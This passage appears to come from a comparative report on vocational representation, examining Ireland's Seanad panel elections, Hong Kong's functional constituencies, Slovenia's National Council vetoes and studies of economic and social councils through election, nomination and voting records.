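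That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The same institution supplied both ratings, so a council that rates itself generously would score high on both even if its mandate had no effect. The activities include research, awareness campaigns and partnerships, none of which shows that a government took any advice. Having an effective mandate is also so close to being influential that the two are linked almost by definition. For example, a council that a minister involves in pension reform has probably already overcome the main obstacle to influencing the reform.

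The formal half of the claim has better support. Of 40 institutions, 29 said that a lack of mandate was no problem for them, yet many of the councils surveyed were having political difficulties, which a broad formal remit evidently did not prevent. Most of the remaining evidence comes from the histories of Italy's, Korea's and Brazil's councils. These support the view that a council fades when the people in power stop needing it.

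A founder can watch for political support but can't write it into a statute the way they can a remit and a budget. That support may depend on who is in office, as it did in Brazil.

### Two studies that the EESC paid for

The EESC funded both recent overviews of national councils in the EU. For the first, a 2011 study by Chabanet and Trechsel of the European University Institute, country experts gathered information online, telephoned representatives of each council, and sent the councils their draft profiles for approval. Five councils replied. This was a reasonable way to establish membership and legal basis, which was most of what the EESC had asked for, but a poor way to find out whether governments used the advice.

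The foreword, by an EESC vice-president, nonetheless describes the councils' network as one that the main EU institutions listen to, but none of the research included asking those institutions. The profile of Austria's council describes employers and unions as prominent in EU policymaking. The first evidence it gives is that EU issues dominate their website, which shows only that they were interested in those issues. The 1994 agreement, in which the government promised to involve them in EU matters, is better evidence, though the promise alone doesn't show that they became prominent.

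The second study, by Mateeva-Kazakova and colleagues in 2024, examined impact in more depth. It drew on 25 interviews, five in each country, with presidents, vice-presidents and other experienced people from the councils. It noted that none of the councils has regular outside evaluations.

Manuel de Lemos, a member of Portugal's council, said in an interview that opinions influence policy when they agree with the dominant political force. His account fits the condition that legislators must still be open to persuasion.

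Plamen Dimitrov, vice-president of Bulgaria's council, thought that politicians had listened more as they became less expert. Bulgaria had gone through six parliaments in three years, and he said some ministries no longer knew how to formulate a question. The sender-receiver model predicts that receivers without capacity of their own will listen more. But Dimitrov also said that competent ministers listen more, which suggests the opposite. Both could be true if a minister needs some knowledge of a subject to recognise good advice on it.

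### Where the two sides disagree

Council members describe more demand for their advice than outside counts show. A French interviewee spoke of "frequent consultations from the government", while Labaronne counted 4.5 outside requests a year. An Italian council member, Giovanni Di Cesare, said many of the CNEL's bills had become law. Mateeva-Kazakova and colleagues found that the CNEL had drafted 47 bills since 1967, and that only three had won approval since 2008. Parliament had merged all three with other proposals on the same subject, so it is hard to tell how much of the final text came from the council.

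The councils in the 2017 survey mostly blamed politics and money, and few admitted to gaps in knowledge. The research on legislators suggests that the councils' own conduct matters too, since they could write faster, learn more and tell people sooner. A complaint about money is hard to assess on its own. In the 2024 study, France's council reported financial constraints on a budget of €45.1 million, while Bulgaria's reported no difficulties with €950,000.

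Councils have several reasons to overrate their influence. Their budgets and members' seats depend on others believing that the work matters. Politicians praise them on formal occasions, as Bulgaria's prime minister did at the twentieth anniversary of its council, but they seldom hear from officials who didn't read their opinions. When a law resembles their recommendation, they may not know that a lobbyist asked for the same thing. Reports of hardship can also be self-serving. The 2017 questionnaire ended by asking what support the councils wanted from AICESIS and the ILO, which gave them some reason to mention a shortage of funds.

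Non-response adds another bias. If about 29 of the 45 respondents had faced political challenges, the share among all 86 institutions could be anywhere from 34 per cent (if none of the non-respondents had) to 81 per cent (if all had). The survey also left out dormant councils, whose advice governments are least likely to be using.

Legislators' answers are biased in the other direction. A member of parliament may honestly say she never read a council's opinion, even though her assistant took an argument from one and passed it on to her. She may also prefer to think the idea was her own. Councils therefore probably overstate how much their advice is used, and legislators somewhat understate it, but the difference in awareness seems too large for forgetfulness alone to explain. Researchers could narrow it by asking the drafter of an opinion and the member who steered the bill about the same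 clause, separately and soon after the vote.

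## Nomination and election records showing who gets the seats

Election records are more reliable evidence than people's memories of whose advice they took. For the vocational seats in Ireland's senate, the Seanad, the official record names every candidate, who nominated them, how they described their work and how many votes they won. Researchers can therefore see at which point seats meant for occupations went to politicians.

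### How Ireland fills 43 seats

The constitution requires panel candidates to have "knowledge and practical experience" of one of five fields. The official handbook, the Oireachtas' *Seanad General Election, January 2025 and Bye-Elections to 2020-2025 Seanad* (2026), gives the agricultural and labour panels 11 seats each, industry and commerce nine, public administration and social services seven, and culture and education five. (The Oireachtas is the Irish parliament, made up of the Seanad and the elected lower house, the Dáil.)

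In 2025, 120 nominating bodies had the right to propose candidates for the panels, among them the Royal Irish Academy, the barristers' council, a publicans' federation and a society for native honey bees. Any four members of the new Dáil or the outgoing Seanad can also propose a candidate, though each member may sign only one nomination. The law guarantees at least 16 of the 43 seats to candidates from each route.

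The clerk of the Seanad then checks that each candidate has the right experience, and a judge settles doubtful cases. This check cannot be very strict. Pat Casey, a hotelier, qualified for the labour panel and won a seat on it. Robbie Gallagher, a senator and estate agent, topped that panel's poll after an association of professional and service unions nominated him.

The final choice belongs to the voters, who numbered 1,171 in 2025 and were all politicians: the incoming deputies, the outgoing senators and up to 949 city and county councillors. Each voter ranks the candidates on all five panels, so a councillor from Kerry helps to choose the members for agriculture, trade unions and the arts. According to the Government of Ireland's *How the Seanad is Elected (Upper House of Parliament)* (2020), voters receive a list of who nominated each candidate, but the ballot paper does not show the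 candidates' parties. Because there are so few voters and nearly all are party members, they know the candidates' parties anyway.

### Why party loyalty decides the result

The election uses proportional representation. A candidate wins by reaching a quota, which is roughly the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats. On the agricultural panel in 2025, there were 1,148 valid votes for 11 seats, so the quota was 96.

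If a party's councillors, deputies and senators cast 400 of those votes and rank their own colleagues first, the party has just over four quotas and can elect four members, regardless of who nominated them. A beekeeper with no party needs 96 politicians to prefer her to their own colleagues. The society that nominated her cannot help much because it has no votes.

The transfers suggest that voters tend to stay with one party. When a candidate is eliminated, each ballot passes to the next person on it. Joe Flaherty of Fianna Fáil, one of the two largest parties, was eliminated from the cultural panel with about 98 votes. Of these, 85 went to the two Fianna Fáil candidates still in the count and only nine to the two other candidates who could still gain votes.

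Small parties and independents make up for their small numbers by trading votes. In 2025 Labour, the Social Democrats and the Greens had an arrangement, and so did the independent councillors. The three-party deal helped Malcolm Noonan, a former Green minister, win 107 first preferences on the agricultural panel, but Labour's Angela Feeney lost a seat there by about a tenth of a vote. Labour sources quoted in The Irish Times' *Seanad election* (2025) said the party had received 20 fewer votes than agreed. The ballot is secret, so nobody can punish a councillor who breaks a deal.

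Occupational organisations could also make deals, but they have nothing to offer in return. Eight trade bodies nominated Adrian Cummins, chief executive of the Restaurants Association of Ireland, and he received eight first-preference votes. Nine charities and campaign groups nominated Joan Carthy, a disability advocate, who received 21. The engineers' institution nominated a chartered engineer, who received two, and the university teachers' federation nominated a lecturer, who received none. The main employers' confederation, the motor industry and the Irish Computer Society supported Sinéad Lucey Brennan, who received 14.

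### The result in 2025

The handbook doesn't give the winners' parties, but The Journal's *All Seanad panels filled as counting concludes* (2025) does. Together they show which route each party used.

| Party | Seats won by candidates of nominating bodies | Seats won by candidates of members of parliament | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fianna Fáil | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Fine Gael | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Sinn Féin | 0 | 6 | 6 |
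| Independents | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Labour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greens, Social Democrats and Aontú | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 21 | 43 |

The nomination route meant for occupations was the more partisan of the two. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael won 19 of its 22 seats, but only seven of the 21 won by candidates nominated by members of parliament. Party members won 20 of the 22 seats on the occupational route, and all 22 winners, including the two independents, listed a current or former political office in their official descriptions.

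One reason is that signatures from members of parliament are scarce, since four of them can nominate only one candidate. The large parties have many more ambitious councillors than that allows, and the nominating bodies offer another way in. Fianna Fáil's director of elections told The Irish Times (*Sinn Féin and Fine Gael gain in Seanad election*, 2025) that party members sought the bodies' nominations on their own and that the party could influence only nominations by members of parliament. So politicians can get these nominations without party headquarters controlling the bodies. Each body also has reason to pick a politician, because a non-politician would get very few votes.

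This explains some odd pairings of nominating bodies and candidates. The Irish Kidney Association nominated the Fianna Fáil senator Mark Daly, and the greyhound owners' federation nominated a solicitor who sat on a county council. The Dental Council nominated a barrister, also a councillor, who lost. A body may gain a useful ally in the Senate this way, but that senator is primarily a party politician.

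Many bodies do not use their right to nominate. Together they could have nominated 144 people in 2025 but nominated 71. Even so, their candidates have won between 19 and 24 of the 43 seats at each of the nine elections since 1989. A reformer who looked only at these seat totals might conclude that vocational representation was healthy.

Politicians who lose elections elsewhere also use the panels. Three members of the previous Dáil won panel seats in 2025: Noonan and two from Sinn Féin, Chris Andrews and Pauline Tully. At least two other winners, Niall Blaney and Margaret Murphy O'Mahony, had been deputies earlier. Flaherty and Anne Rabbitte, both former Fianna Fáil deputies, lost on the panels, but the Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister, then made them two of the 11 senators he appoints. Six of those 11 had just lost panel elections.

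### How the plan failed in 1938

De Valera, who designed the Seanad, explained in 1957 that he had hoped vocational organisations would one day elect the panel members themselves. Until then, he had thought it would not matter much who voted, because the voters could choose only among people with a vocational background. According to his account, quoted in the debate recorded in the Oireachtas' *Seanad Electoral Law Commission* (1960), the nominating bodies chose names with parties in mind because they knew politicians would be voting.

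He could have let occupations vote from the start, but there were no lists of voters. In a November 1937 letter in the records of the Oireachtas (1937), the Minister for Industry and Commerce wrote that nobody could draw up vocational registers in time for the first election, and doubted that satisfactory ones would ever be possible unless the public became much better organised by occupation.

The first elections, in March and August 1938, had only about 355 voters, and five to eight votes were often enough for a seat. History Hub, an Irish history website, describes the Ballingarry Cottage Tenants and Rural Works Association, which came from a Limerick village of fewer than 500 people and had the same right to nominate as the whole trade union movement. According to one deputy, it kept no books and had no treasurer or secretary. Two members of Fianna Fáil, which was then in government,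 won seats as its candidates, while the Royal Irish Academy, the Royal Dublin Society, the College of Surgeons and the teachers' associations won none. Labour boycotted the election in protest at bodies like the Ballingarry association.

Such a small electorate was also open to bribery. In 1944 the police caught a civil servant buying votes, at £65 for one and £50 for what he thought was another, and a court convicted him and his stepbrother. Eight votes at £50 each would have cost £400, slightly more than a senator's annual tax-free salary of £360. A 1947 law raised the number of voters to about 900, gave each panel its own ballot and defined what counted as a nominating body. Bribery seems to have stopped, but the added voters were also councillors, so the parties kept control.

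### The 1943 commission and later reform plans

In July 1938, a senator asked for a commission on extending vocational organisation (Oireachtas, 1938). The government set one up under Michael Browne, the Catholic bishop of Galway. The commission finished its work in 1943 and published a 539-page report (Commission on Vocational Organisation, 1944). It concluded that the Seanad's vocational character had "never been permitted to survive the workings of party conflict".

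The government did very little with the report. In March 1945, de Valera told the Dáil that departments were still examining it and that a decision would be premature (Oireachtas, *Vocational Organisation*, 1945).

The next serious plan came from a commission that de Valera appointed in 1958, after a deputy had proposed abolishing the Seanad. Almost all its members agreed that vocational bodies should both nominate and elect 23 of the 43 panel members. Together with the six university members, this would have put 29 senators outside direct party control and left 31 within it.

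When senators debated this in 1960, people with experience of vocational bodies objected, as did party loyalists. The senator who seconded the motion feared that party fights would break out inside the societies once they had seats to award. He suggested adding 100 to 200 voters from the relevant organisations to the roughly 850 politicians who voted on each panel. On an 11-seat panel, 200 extra voters would have given the organisations about 19 per cent of the vote, enough for two seats if they voted together, while 100 would have been enough for one.

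Another senator, who had been president of several vocational bodies, had once campaigned for a vocational Seanad but had changed his mind. He argued that 60 people from 60 walks of life would have 60 outlooks, and that a legislature needs parties to turn outlooks into a policy. His argument has some merit, though a chamber that can only delay bills needs a common policy less than a government does. Even the independent senator who proposed the reform admitted that party members often kept the house running late at night when others had gone home.

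The plan was never carried out, though it did not need a referendum. Article 19 of the constitution, reprinted in the All-Party Oireachtas Committee's *Second Progress Report* (1997), allows an ordinary law to let vocational groups elect panel members directly. The committee decided against giving the Seanad more power, noting that in practice it is not allowed to frustrate the Dáil.

By 2018, some 13 official reports since 1928 had recommended Seanad reform, according to eolas. Maurice Manning, the former senator who led the 2015 working group, said its plan for public election was compatible with the constitution, according to The Irish Times' *Seanad reform plan would give election vote to all Irish citizens*. Eighteen months later Brendan Howlin, then the Labour leader, complained in the Dáil that the group meant to take the plan forward had not met (debates of the Oireachtas, 2016).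 A later group's report proposed 34 directly elected seats instead of 36. A speaker in the debates of the Oireachtas (2019) wanted to wait for a referendum result before widening the franchise.

The reasons given for delaying reform have varied, but the people who would have to pass it have stayed much the same. Deputies and senators vote in panel elections, and defeated deputies use the seats to stay in politics. Councillors, who hold about four-fifths of the votes, are the deputies' local organisers. All three groups would lose something from reform, while most voters hardly notice the Seanad. This probably explains the delay better than any disagreement over the details of reform.

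### Hong Kong lets the fields vote

Hong Kong's functional constituencies, which Britain's colonial government introduced in 1985, avoid Ireland's problem because each field chooses its own legislator, and councillors from elsewhere have no say. The difficulty in Hong Kong has been deciding who belongs to a field.

In law, accountancy and teaching, individual members of the profession vote. In finance, insurance and much of commerce, companies or associations vote through a person they name, a system called corporate voting. An owner with five qualifying companies can control five votes, while the companies' employees have none. Simon Young and Anthony Law criticised this in *A Critical Introduction to Hong Kong's Functional Constituencies* (2004), a study for the think tank Civic Exchange.

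In 2016 the finance constituency had about 125 voters and the education constituency about 88,000. Each elected one member, so one bank's vote carried as much weight as roughly 700 teachers' votes.

With so few voters, the leading firms can agree on a candidate beforehand, and a challenger can count the votes and see that standing is pointless. In 2008, 14 of the 30 functional seats had only one candidate. An uncontested seat may mean that everyone is content with the member, but this many suggest that small electorates discouraged challengers. Christine Loh, a former legislator who edited a 2006 book on the system, was among the critics who argued that it entrenched business privilege. The members' votes in the legislature are the best evidence of whom they served.

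By contrast, lawyers, teachers, social workers, accountants and information technology professionals, who voted as individuals, repeatedly elected opponents of the government before 2021. This is good evidence against the prediction that whoever controls nomination gets the seats. Thousands of people voted by secret ballot, and the government did not control who stood. Professionals and companies probably differed in their politics anyway, so the voting method can't explain the whole difference, but individual voting made it much harder for a few firms or officials to decide the result.

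### The changes of 2021

In 2021, after mass protests and a national security law, the Chinese authorities rewrote Hong Kong's electoral system. They abolished the five "super seats", functional seats that more than three million people with no other functional vote had been able to vote for since 2012. The number of functional seats fell from 35 to 30, while the legislature grew from 70 members to 90.

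The authorities also changed who could vote. The information technology seat, which an opposition member had held, became a seat for technology and innovation. About 12,000 people and organisations, most of them individual professionals, could vote for the old seat. Fewer than a hundred organisations could vote for the new one, so the individual professionals lost their vote.

The change in who could stand mattered even more. Every candidate, including those for functional seats, now needs nominations from each of the five sectors of the Election Committee, a 1,500-member body dominated by government supporters. A separate committee, made up mostly of senior officials, then decides whether the candidate is eligible, and its decisions cannot be challenged in court.

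At the first election under these rules, in December 2021, only one of the 90 winners, Tik Chi-yuen, described himself as outside the pro-government camp. He won the social welfare seat, where individuals still vote. He did not stand in the latest election, on 7 December 2025, when 60 candidates, all approved by the eligibility committee, contested the 30 functional seats. No opposition party took part, and all the winners supported the system.

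Every seat is therefore contested now, but observers can learn little from these contests because officials have approved all the candidates. The new system gives the government control over all of the seats, many of which business interests could capture before.

### Appointment by governments

National governments choose the EESC's members without an election. Each government proposes people for its country's seats, and the governments, meeting in the Council, adopt the list for a five-year term. The Council may consult European employers' and workers' organisations but does not have to follow their views. A ministry in each capital makes the deciding choice, often after consulting the national organisations that already have seats.

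National governments nominate the members of the European Economic and Social Committee, which exposes it to influence from many governments at once. The largest countries each have 24 of its 329 seats, or about 7 per cent, so no single government can choose the majority. In Ireland's Seanad, the Taoiseach alone appoints 18 per cent of the members. Appointment is therefore more dangerous in a national body, where one government appoints, than in an international one.

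Appointment can also do some good. According to eolas, several Taoisigh used their nominations between 1982 and 2002 to bring people from Northern Ireland into the Seanad, including Seamus Mallon, a leading nationalist politician. Panel elections were unlikely to do that reliably. But nominations also put six losing candidates into the Seanad in 2025, and the rules don't favour either use.

### Keeping out newcomers

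When a law allots seats to organised groups, somebody has to decide which groups count. Hong Kong's electoral law sets out each constituency's voters in detail, often naming the organisations, so a new association needs an amendment to get a vote. Fixed allocations like this go out of date. Hong Kong still has a seat for textiles and garments, although most of its factories moved to mainland China decades ago.

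Ireland's register is more open. The clerk of the Seanad revises it every year, and organisations can appeal if they are refused. The main restrictions are that an organisation must represent one of the five fields and must not be mainly profit-making. It can register for only one panel. But the labour panel, which the constitution says covers labour "whether organised or unorganised", has only two nominating bodies, both federations of unions and staff associations. An unorganised worker can get onto the panel only if four members of parliament nominate them.

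The five panels have not changed since 1937. The Irish Computer Society shares one with publicans, builders, hotels and a caravan society, and the panel's 48 bodies compete for nine seats. A new body can join the register fairly easily, but it gains only the right to propose candidates, whom politicians then vote on.

In the EESC, a newcomer has to persuade a government. A ministry that has dealt with the same two union confederations for 30 years has little reason to offend them by giving a seat to a third. But a system with no gatekeeper would let anyone found an association just to collect a nomination, as Ballingarry showed.

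### The people who did get in

Defenders of the Seanad point to members who do not fit the party pattern. Frances Black, a singer who runs an addiction charity, kept her seat on the industrial panel in 2025. She is known for championing the Occupied Territories Bill, which would ban trade with Israeli settlements. Eileen Flynn won a seat on the administrative panel, and The Journal called her the first member of the Traveller community, an Irish ethnic minority, to be elected to the Oireachtas. Ó Muineacháin (2010) defended the Seanad by citing Shane Ross, an independent senator for the University of Dublin, who exposed waste at FÁS, the state training agency.

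A purely party chamber might well have missed these contributions, but vocational bodies nominated none of the three. Ross came from a university constituency, and members of parliament nominated the other two. Black's nominators included Flynn and two independent senators from the universities, Lynn Ruane and Alice-Mary Higgins. The independents survived by helping each other, as parties do.

Joe Conway, a teacher and public representative, is the best example of the vocational route working. A state agency for Irish-speaking areas nominated him for the cultural panel, and he won as an independent. But he relied on independents' votes as much as party candidates rely on their party's. He received 48 votes when an independent councillor was eliminated, and later avoided elimination himself by about two-thirds of a vote, ahead of a Fianna Fáil senator.

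Some of those elected, including party members, know the field they nominally represent. Three of the six nominating-body candidates who won agricultural seats described themselves as farmers. Gerard Craughwell, an independent on the labour panel, is a former president of a teachers' union. So the panels still have some members with vocational experience, but the voters decide how many.

The six university seats allow a comparison within the same chamber. Any ten graduates could nominate a candidate, about 189,000 people could vote, and independents won all six seats. Graduates may prefer independents, and they are not representative of the country. Still, independents won only six of the 43 panel seats, a large difference for seats with the same powers.

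### Which step decided the outcome

| Route | Who proposes candidates | Who chooses | Who gets the seats | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish panels, nominating bodies | 120 organisations | About 1,170 politicians | Party members, 20 of 22 | The vote |
| Irish panels, members of parliament | Any four members | The same politicians | Party members, 17 of 21 | The vote |
| Irish university seats | Ten graduates | About 189,000 graduates | Six independents | The vote |
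| Hong Kong business seats before 2021 | Voters in the field | Companies and associations | Often the only candidate | Deciding who counts as a voter |
| Hong Kong professional seats before 2021 | Voters in the field | Individual professionals | Often opponents of the government | The vote |
| Hong Kong functional seats since 2021 | Voters in the field and the Election Committee | Voters in the field | Government supporters | Permission to stand |
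| EESC | National governments | The same governments, in the Council | People their governments propose | The government's choice |

The prediction about nomination needs correcting. The Irish bodies control half the nominations but still lose the seats because politicians cast the votes. Nomination decides the result only when someone can use it to exclude everyone else, as in Hong Kong since 2021 and in the EESC. Otherwise the voters decide, so founders should worry most about who gets to vote.

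Large electorates of individuals were the hardest to capture. Organisations can also choose their own representatives without politicians' involvement, as they did for Bavaria's Senate. The political scientists John Coakley and Michael Laver, who wrote a study for the All-Party Oireachtas Committee, described it as a non-party body. But it had almost no power, so the parties had little to gain by capturing it.

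Coakley and Laver also compared the 58 national second chambers that existed in 1996. Thirteen of the 24 directly elected chambers were at least roughly as powerful as the lower house, against two of the 15 indirectly elected and two of the 15 appointed. They classed only the Seanad as mainly vocational, and it was among the weak chambers. They called their ratings crude. The pattern may also reflect the founders' intentions more than any effect of selection, since a government that wants a weak second chamber has good reason to keep the public from electing it.

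## Voting and veto records of chambers with formal powers

A chamber full of party members could still be useful if it stopped or fixed bad laws. Slovenia's National Council, Ireland's Seanad and Hong Kong's Legislative Council can do more than advise, and they record their votes, so researchers can count how often members used their powers and on what subjects.

### Slovenia's veto

Employers hold four of the National Council's 18 functional seats, employees hold four, farming, small trades and the professions share four, and non-commercial fields hold six. Organisations in each field choose the members through electors, and larger organisations get more electors. Municipal councils pick the electors for the 22 local seats. According to the *Report on Bicameralism*, written for the Council of Europe's constitutional law advisers (the Venice Commission), parties control the local choices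 in practice, and most local members belong to a party.

If 80 of the National Assembly's 90 deputies vote and a law passes by 42 to 38, the government needs four more votes from absent deputies or opponents to override a veto, which takes 46. The governing parties held 53 seats after the 2022 election, so they could override a veto on their own with up to seven of their deputies absent. A coalition with 47 seats could do so with only one absent.

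The Council itself needs only a majority of the votes cast to veto a law. The Council's (Državni svet's) official record of a vote on a VAT law, *Rezultati glasovanja na 14. izredni seji Državnega sveta* (2024), shows 13 members for a veto, 12 against, and six present but not voting. So 13 people, fewer than a third of the Council, could send a law back to the Assembly.

| Date | Law | For a veto | Against |
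|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Emergency health measures | 20 | 8 |
| November 2024 | VAT | 13 | 12 |
| 1 October 2025 | Administrative procedure | 18 | 5 |
| 9 October 2025 | Kindergartens | 16 | 6 |
| May 2026 | Package on tax, welfare, health and work | 14 | 21 |

No more than half of the 40 members supported any of the four vetoes in the table. Državni svet's *Rezultati glasovanja na 20. izredni seji Državnega sveta* (2025) lists 32 members as present for the vote on administrative procedure, nine of whom did not vote.

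A veto by Slovenia's National Council often fails to stop a law. In October 2022 the Assembly took one week to override the veto of a law allowing same-sex marriage, according to *National Council (Slovenia)*. It also overrode the veto of an animal protection law, and the Council then went to the constitutional court, according to Združenje občin's *12. redna seja DS RS*. The Council vetoed a new hospitality law in July 2025, but the law must have passed again, because parliament suspended it the following year.

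These cases are too few to give a success rate, and the Council doesn't use one to judge its own work. Its *Obrazložitve zaključnega računa za leto 2024*, the explanation of its 2024 accounts, sets goals and measures progress by the number of meetings, public consultations, foreign visits and similar activities. None of these indicators counts vetoes or the second votes that followed. Records of both exist, and Slovenians would learn far more from a table of vetoes and overrides for each five-year term than from the number of meetings.

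### Whose interests the vetoes served

If chambers use their vetoes to protect incumbents, as the theory predicts, most of Slovenia's vetoes should concern costs to the groups with seats, and many do. The 2023 health law extended the period for which employers must cover sick pay from 20 days to 30, according to Združenje občin's *10. izredna seja DS RS* (2023). In 2017 the Council vetoed a budget law over grants to municipalities (Državni svet, 2017). The kindergarten veto followed a request from municipal associations, one of which, Združenje občin, reported the vote in *21. izredna seja DS RS* (2025). In November 2024 the Council unanimously vetoed a bill that cut its own funding by nearly half a million euros without consultation (STA's *Upper chamber vetoes budget bill over funding cut*, 2024). It had spent €3.1 million that year.

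On 22 July 2025 the Council vetoed four laws at one sitting, and Državni svet (2025) gives the reasons. Its agriculture commission objected to a ban on keeping hens in enriched cages from 2029 and a ban on castrating piglets without anaesthetic. It argued that Slovenian farmers would lose business to imports from countries without such rules. The employers and the group for farmers, trades and professions opposed the hospitality law because it restricted short-term letting to tourists. A third veto, on medical cannabis, is harder to classify. Supporters of the veto said the law would hand production to a select few and shut out existing hemp growers, so they were defending small growers against larger producers.

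The fourth law allowed assisted dying. No trade stood to gain or lose much from it, or from same-sex marriage. *Bicameralism in Slovenia throughout a Three-Dimensional Approach* (Štrus and Brezovnik, 2023) offers a different explanation, that opposition parties often use the Council for their own ideological purposes, mainly through the local members. It finds the functional members more expert and more closely tied to the people they represent. Functional members held 45 per cent of the seats but proposed 24 of the Council's 42 legislative initiatives between 2017 and 2022, or 57 per cent.

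A vote in May 2026 gives a little more evidence for the party explanation. The Council elected in 2022 had vetoed at least nine laws between December 2023 and October 2025. A newly elected Assembly then passed a package of changes to tax, welfare, health and employment law, which also suspended the hospitality law. The employees' members asked for a veto. They complained that deputies had rushed the bill through extraordinary sessions, leaving the Council no time to give an opinion, and had included tax provisions partly to prevent a referendum. They lost by 14 votes to 21, according to Državni svet (2026). Members may have sympathised more with the new majority, but employers and small businesses had also wanted to end the hospitality law, so we can't tell from this vote alone whether members were following party sympathies or trade interests.

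### A veto without amendments

The Council can only veto a whole law, so it can't correct a single mistake in a law it otherwise accepts. Opponents of the hospitality law complained about this, because they objected to the parts on letting and had to veto everything else as well. When the Assembly votes again, it can't debate or amend the text, and its second decision is final, according to the National Council's *Competences*. The Council can propose changes while a bill is in committee, but they reach a vote only if someone entitled to table amendments adopts them.

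The Council once had a stronger power, the right to call a referendum on a law. In July 2007 it vetoed a law on the ownership of insurance companies, and the Assembly passed the law again unchanged. The Council then called a referendum, and voters rejected the law. It used this right only twice before a constitutional amendment removed it in 2013. The removal fits the prediction that elected politicians keep such chambers weak, although the amendment also took the right away from deputies. Since then, a referendum has required a request from 40,000 voters. Opponents of the assisted dying law collected enough signatures after the Assembly had overridden the veto, and in November 2025 voters rejected the law.

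### Ireland's Seanad and its two rejections

The Seanad can delay an ordinary bill for 90 days and a money bill, such as the annual finance bill, for 21 days. Its predecessor, the senate of the Irish Free State, could delay a bill for nine months, and from 1928 for eighteen months, and it used this power to delay its own abolition. According to the record of the Oireachtas, the Dáil sent the abolition bill back to the senate in December 1935, waited the required sixty days, and in May 1936 resolved that the bill had passed both houses.

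Lynch and Groves (2022), in *Seanad Éireann*, report that the present Seanad has defeated only two government bills since 1937. One dealt with pawnbrokers, and the other would have replaced proportional representation with the British voting system. The voting bill went to a referendum anyway, and the public narrowly rejected it in June 1959. Senator Catherine McGuinness argued in 1983 that the Seanad's rejection had influenced those voters, but she was then urging senators to reject another constitutional amendment, so she had a motive to think so. According to eolas, the Seanad last rejected a bill from the Dáil in 1964.

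The Taoiseach's 11 nominees help explain why there have been so few. A majority in the Seanad is 31 of 60, so a government with 11 loyal nominees needs only 20 of the other 49 senators, or 41 per cent. In 2025 Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, who govern together, won 26 panel seats, which gives them 37 votes if every nominee supports them.

Senators who want to improve a bill also do better by bargaining over amendments than by rejecting it. If they reject it, the Dáil can pass it anyway after the delay, and they lose any changes they had already persuaded the minister to accept.

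### The amendment record

Defenders of the Seanad rest their case on these amendments. Lynch and Groves, who work for the Irish parliament, bring together several counts.

| Period | Bills counted | Amended in the senate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–36 (Free State senate) | 489 government bills | 182 | 37% |
| 1938–66 | 743 government bills | 157 | 21% |
| 2000–21 | 315 government bills that started in the Seanad | 110 | 35% |

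The Free State senate could delay bills for longer than its successor and, in its early years, had mostly independent members. It amended a larger share of bills, and the Dáil accepted virtually all of its changes. It also used its veto to suspend nine bills, and the government gave up on two of them. The share of bills amended fell after 1937, as one would expect from a weaker and more partisan house, but the governments and their bills had also changed.

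The figure for 2000–21 does not show a recovery. A bill that starts in the Seanad gets its first detailed examination there, so ministers use that stage to correct their own drafts. Most bills in the earlier periods had already been through the Dáil. In another count, covering the years up to 1995, the Seanad had amended only 18 per cent of bills.

These amendment counts mix technical corrections with substantive changes. They also don't show who first proposed a change, since a minister often rejects a senator's amendment and later introduces a government version of it. Tracing each government amendment back through the debate would show whether a senator had asked for it first.

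Some individual cases are persuasive evidence that senators influenced legislation. In 2000 the government planned to ban opinion polls in the week before an election, but dropped the ban after senators found a loophole. In 1923 and 1924 senators objected to a bill that let ministers alone set the salaries of district judges, and the bill was changed so that parliament would vote on them. History Hub gives a Seanad debate in early 1943 much of the credit for blocking a school attendance bill that critics thought intolerant, though the Supreme Court finally struck the bill down.

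Senators can also delay a bill without rejecting it. When a government without a secure majority tried to speed up a bill on choosing judges, they voted 25 to 15 to debate the future of Europe that day instead (Irish Legal News' *Senators defeat Government attempt to hurry judicial appointments bill through Seanad*). After long debate and many amendments, the bill lapsed before becoming law. Governments have the least time to spare near the end of a parliament, so a modest delaying power can kill a bill then.

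### Hong Kong's separate majorities

Hong Kong gave its functional members a stronger power than either European chamber has, but only over proposals from legislators. Until 2021, unlike government measures, motions, bills and amendments introduced by members needed separate majorities of the functional and the geographical members present.

From 2012 to 2021 each group had 35 seats. Suppose all 70 members attend, and a member's motion wins 24 geographical votes and 17 functional ones. It has 41 of the 70 votes, or 59 per cent, but it fails because 17 is one short of a majority in the functional group. A government bill with the same votes would pass. A member's motion could win as much as 74 per cent of the house, with all 35 geographical votes and 17 functional ones, and still fail, because any 18 members of one group could block it.

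South China Morning Post's *Split voting is crippling Legco, critics warn* describes two cases from the 2008–09 session, when each group had 30 seats. One was a motion for the government to buy back shares in Link Reit, a trust that had taken over shopping centres on public housing estates. Members supported it by 27 to 17 overall, but 13 of the 22 functional members present voted against. The other was an amendment on policy for the elderly, which had a 25 to 6 majority overall. Functional members voted 10 to 6 in favour, but another eight were present and abstained, so the amendment needed 13 functional votes.

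The rule let members defeat a motion by abstaining, without voting against it. The monitoring group Catholic Monitors asked whether the city's largest pro-Beijing party was abstaining on livelihood issues to avoid openly opposing its working-class supporters. The group counted a record 98 motions in the 2012–13 session that failed only because of the separate majorities (South China Morning Post's *'Split voting' and abstentions kill record number of Legco proposals*). Many members' motions have no legal force, so the rule did not necessarily stop 98 laws. But some motions had real consequences. The functional members blocked a motion to use the legislature's powers to investigate how the government had awarded television licences, although the geographical members supported it.

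In 2008–09 more than a third of the motions from pro-democracy members failed, compared with one in six from their opponents. This gap is weaker evidence than the 98 cases, since a motion may fail simply because most members dislike it. For example, Legislative Council (2012) records a vote in which 19 functional members opposed an amendment that only one geographical member supported, so it would have failed under any rule.

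These votes do not fit the prediction about incumbents very well. Functional members did sometimes defend business, but the separate-majority rule mainly protected the government from scrutiny by popularly elected legislators. Because the rule exempted government measures, it gave functional members no extra power to stop a government policy that hurt their own trades.

### Hong Kong since 2021

The rule still applies, but the Election Committee's 40 members now form one of the two groups. Twenty of them, or 22 per cent of the house, can block a member's proposal by opposing it or abstaining, since a tie is not a majority. They seldom have much reason to, as there is no opposition left. A South China Morning Post guide to the legislature calls the first term under the new system largely uneventful, and the legislature's president, Andrew Leung, conceded that the legislative process had become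 "boring".

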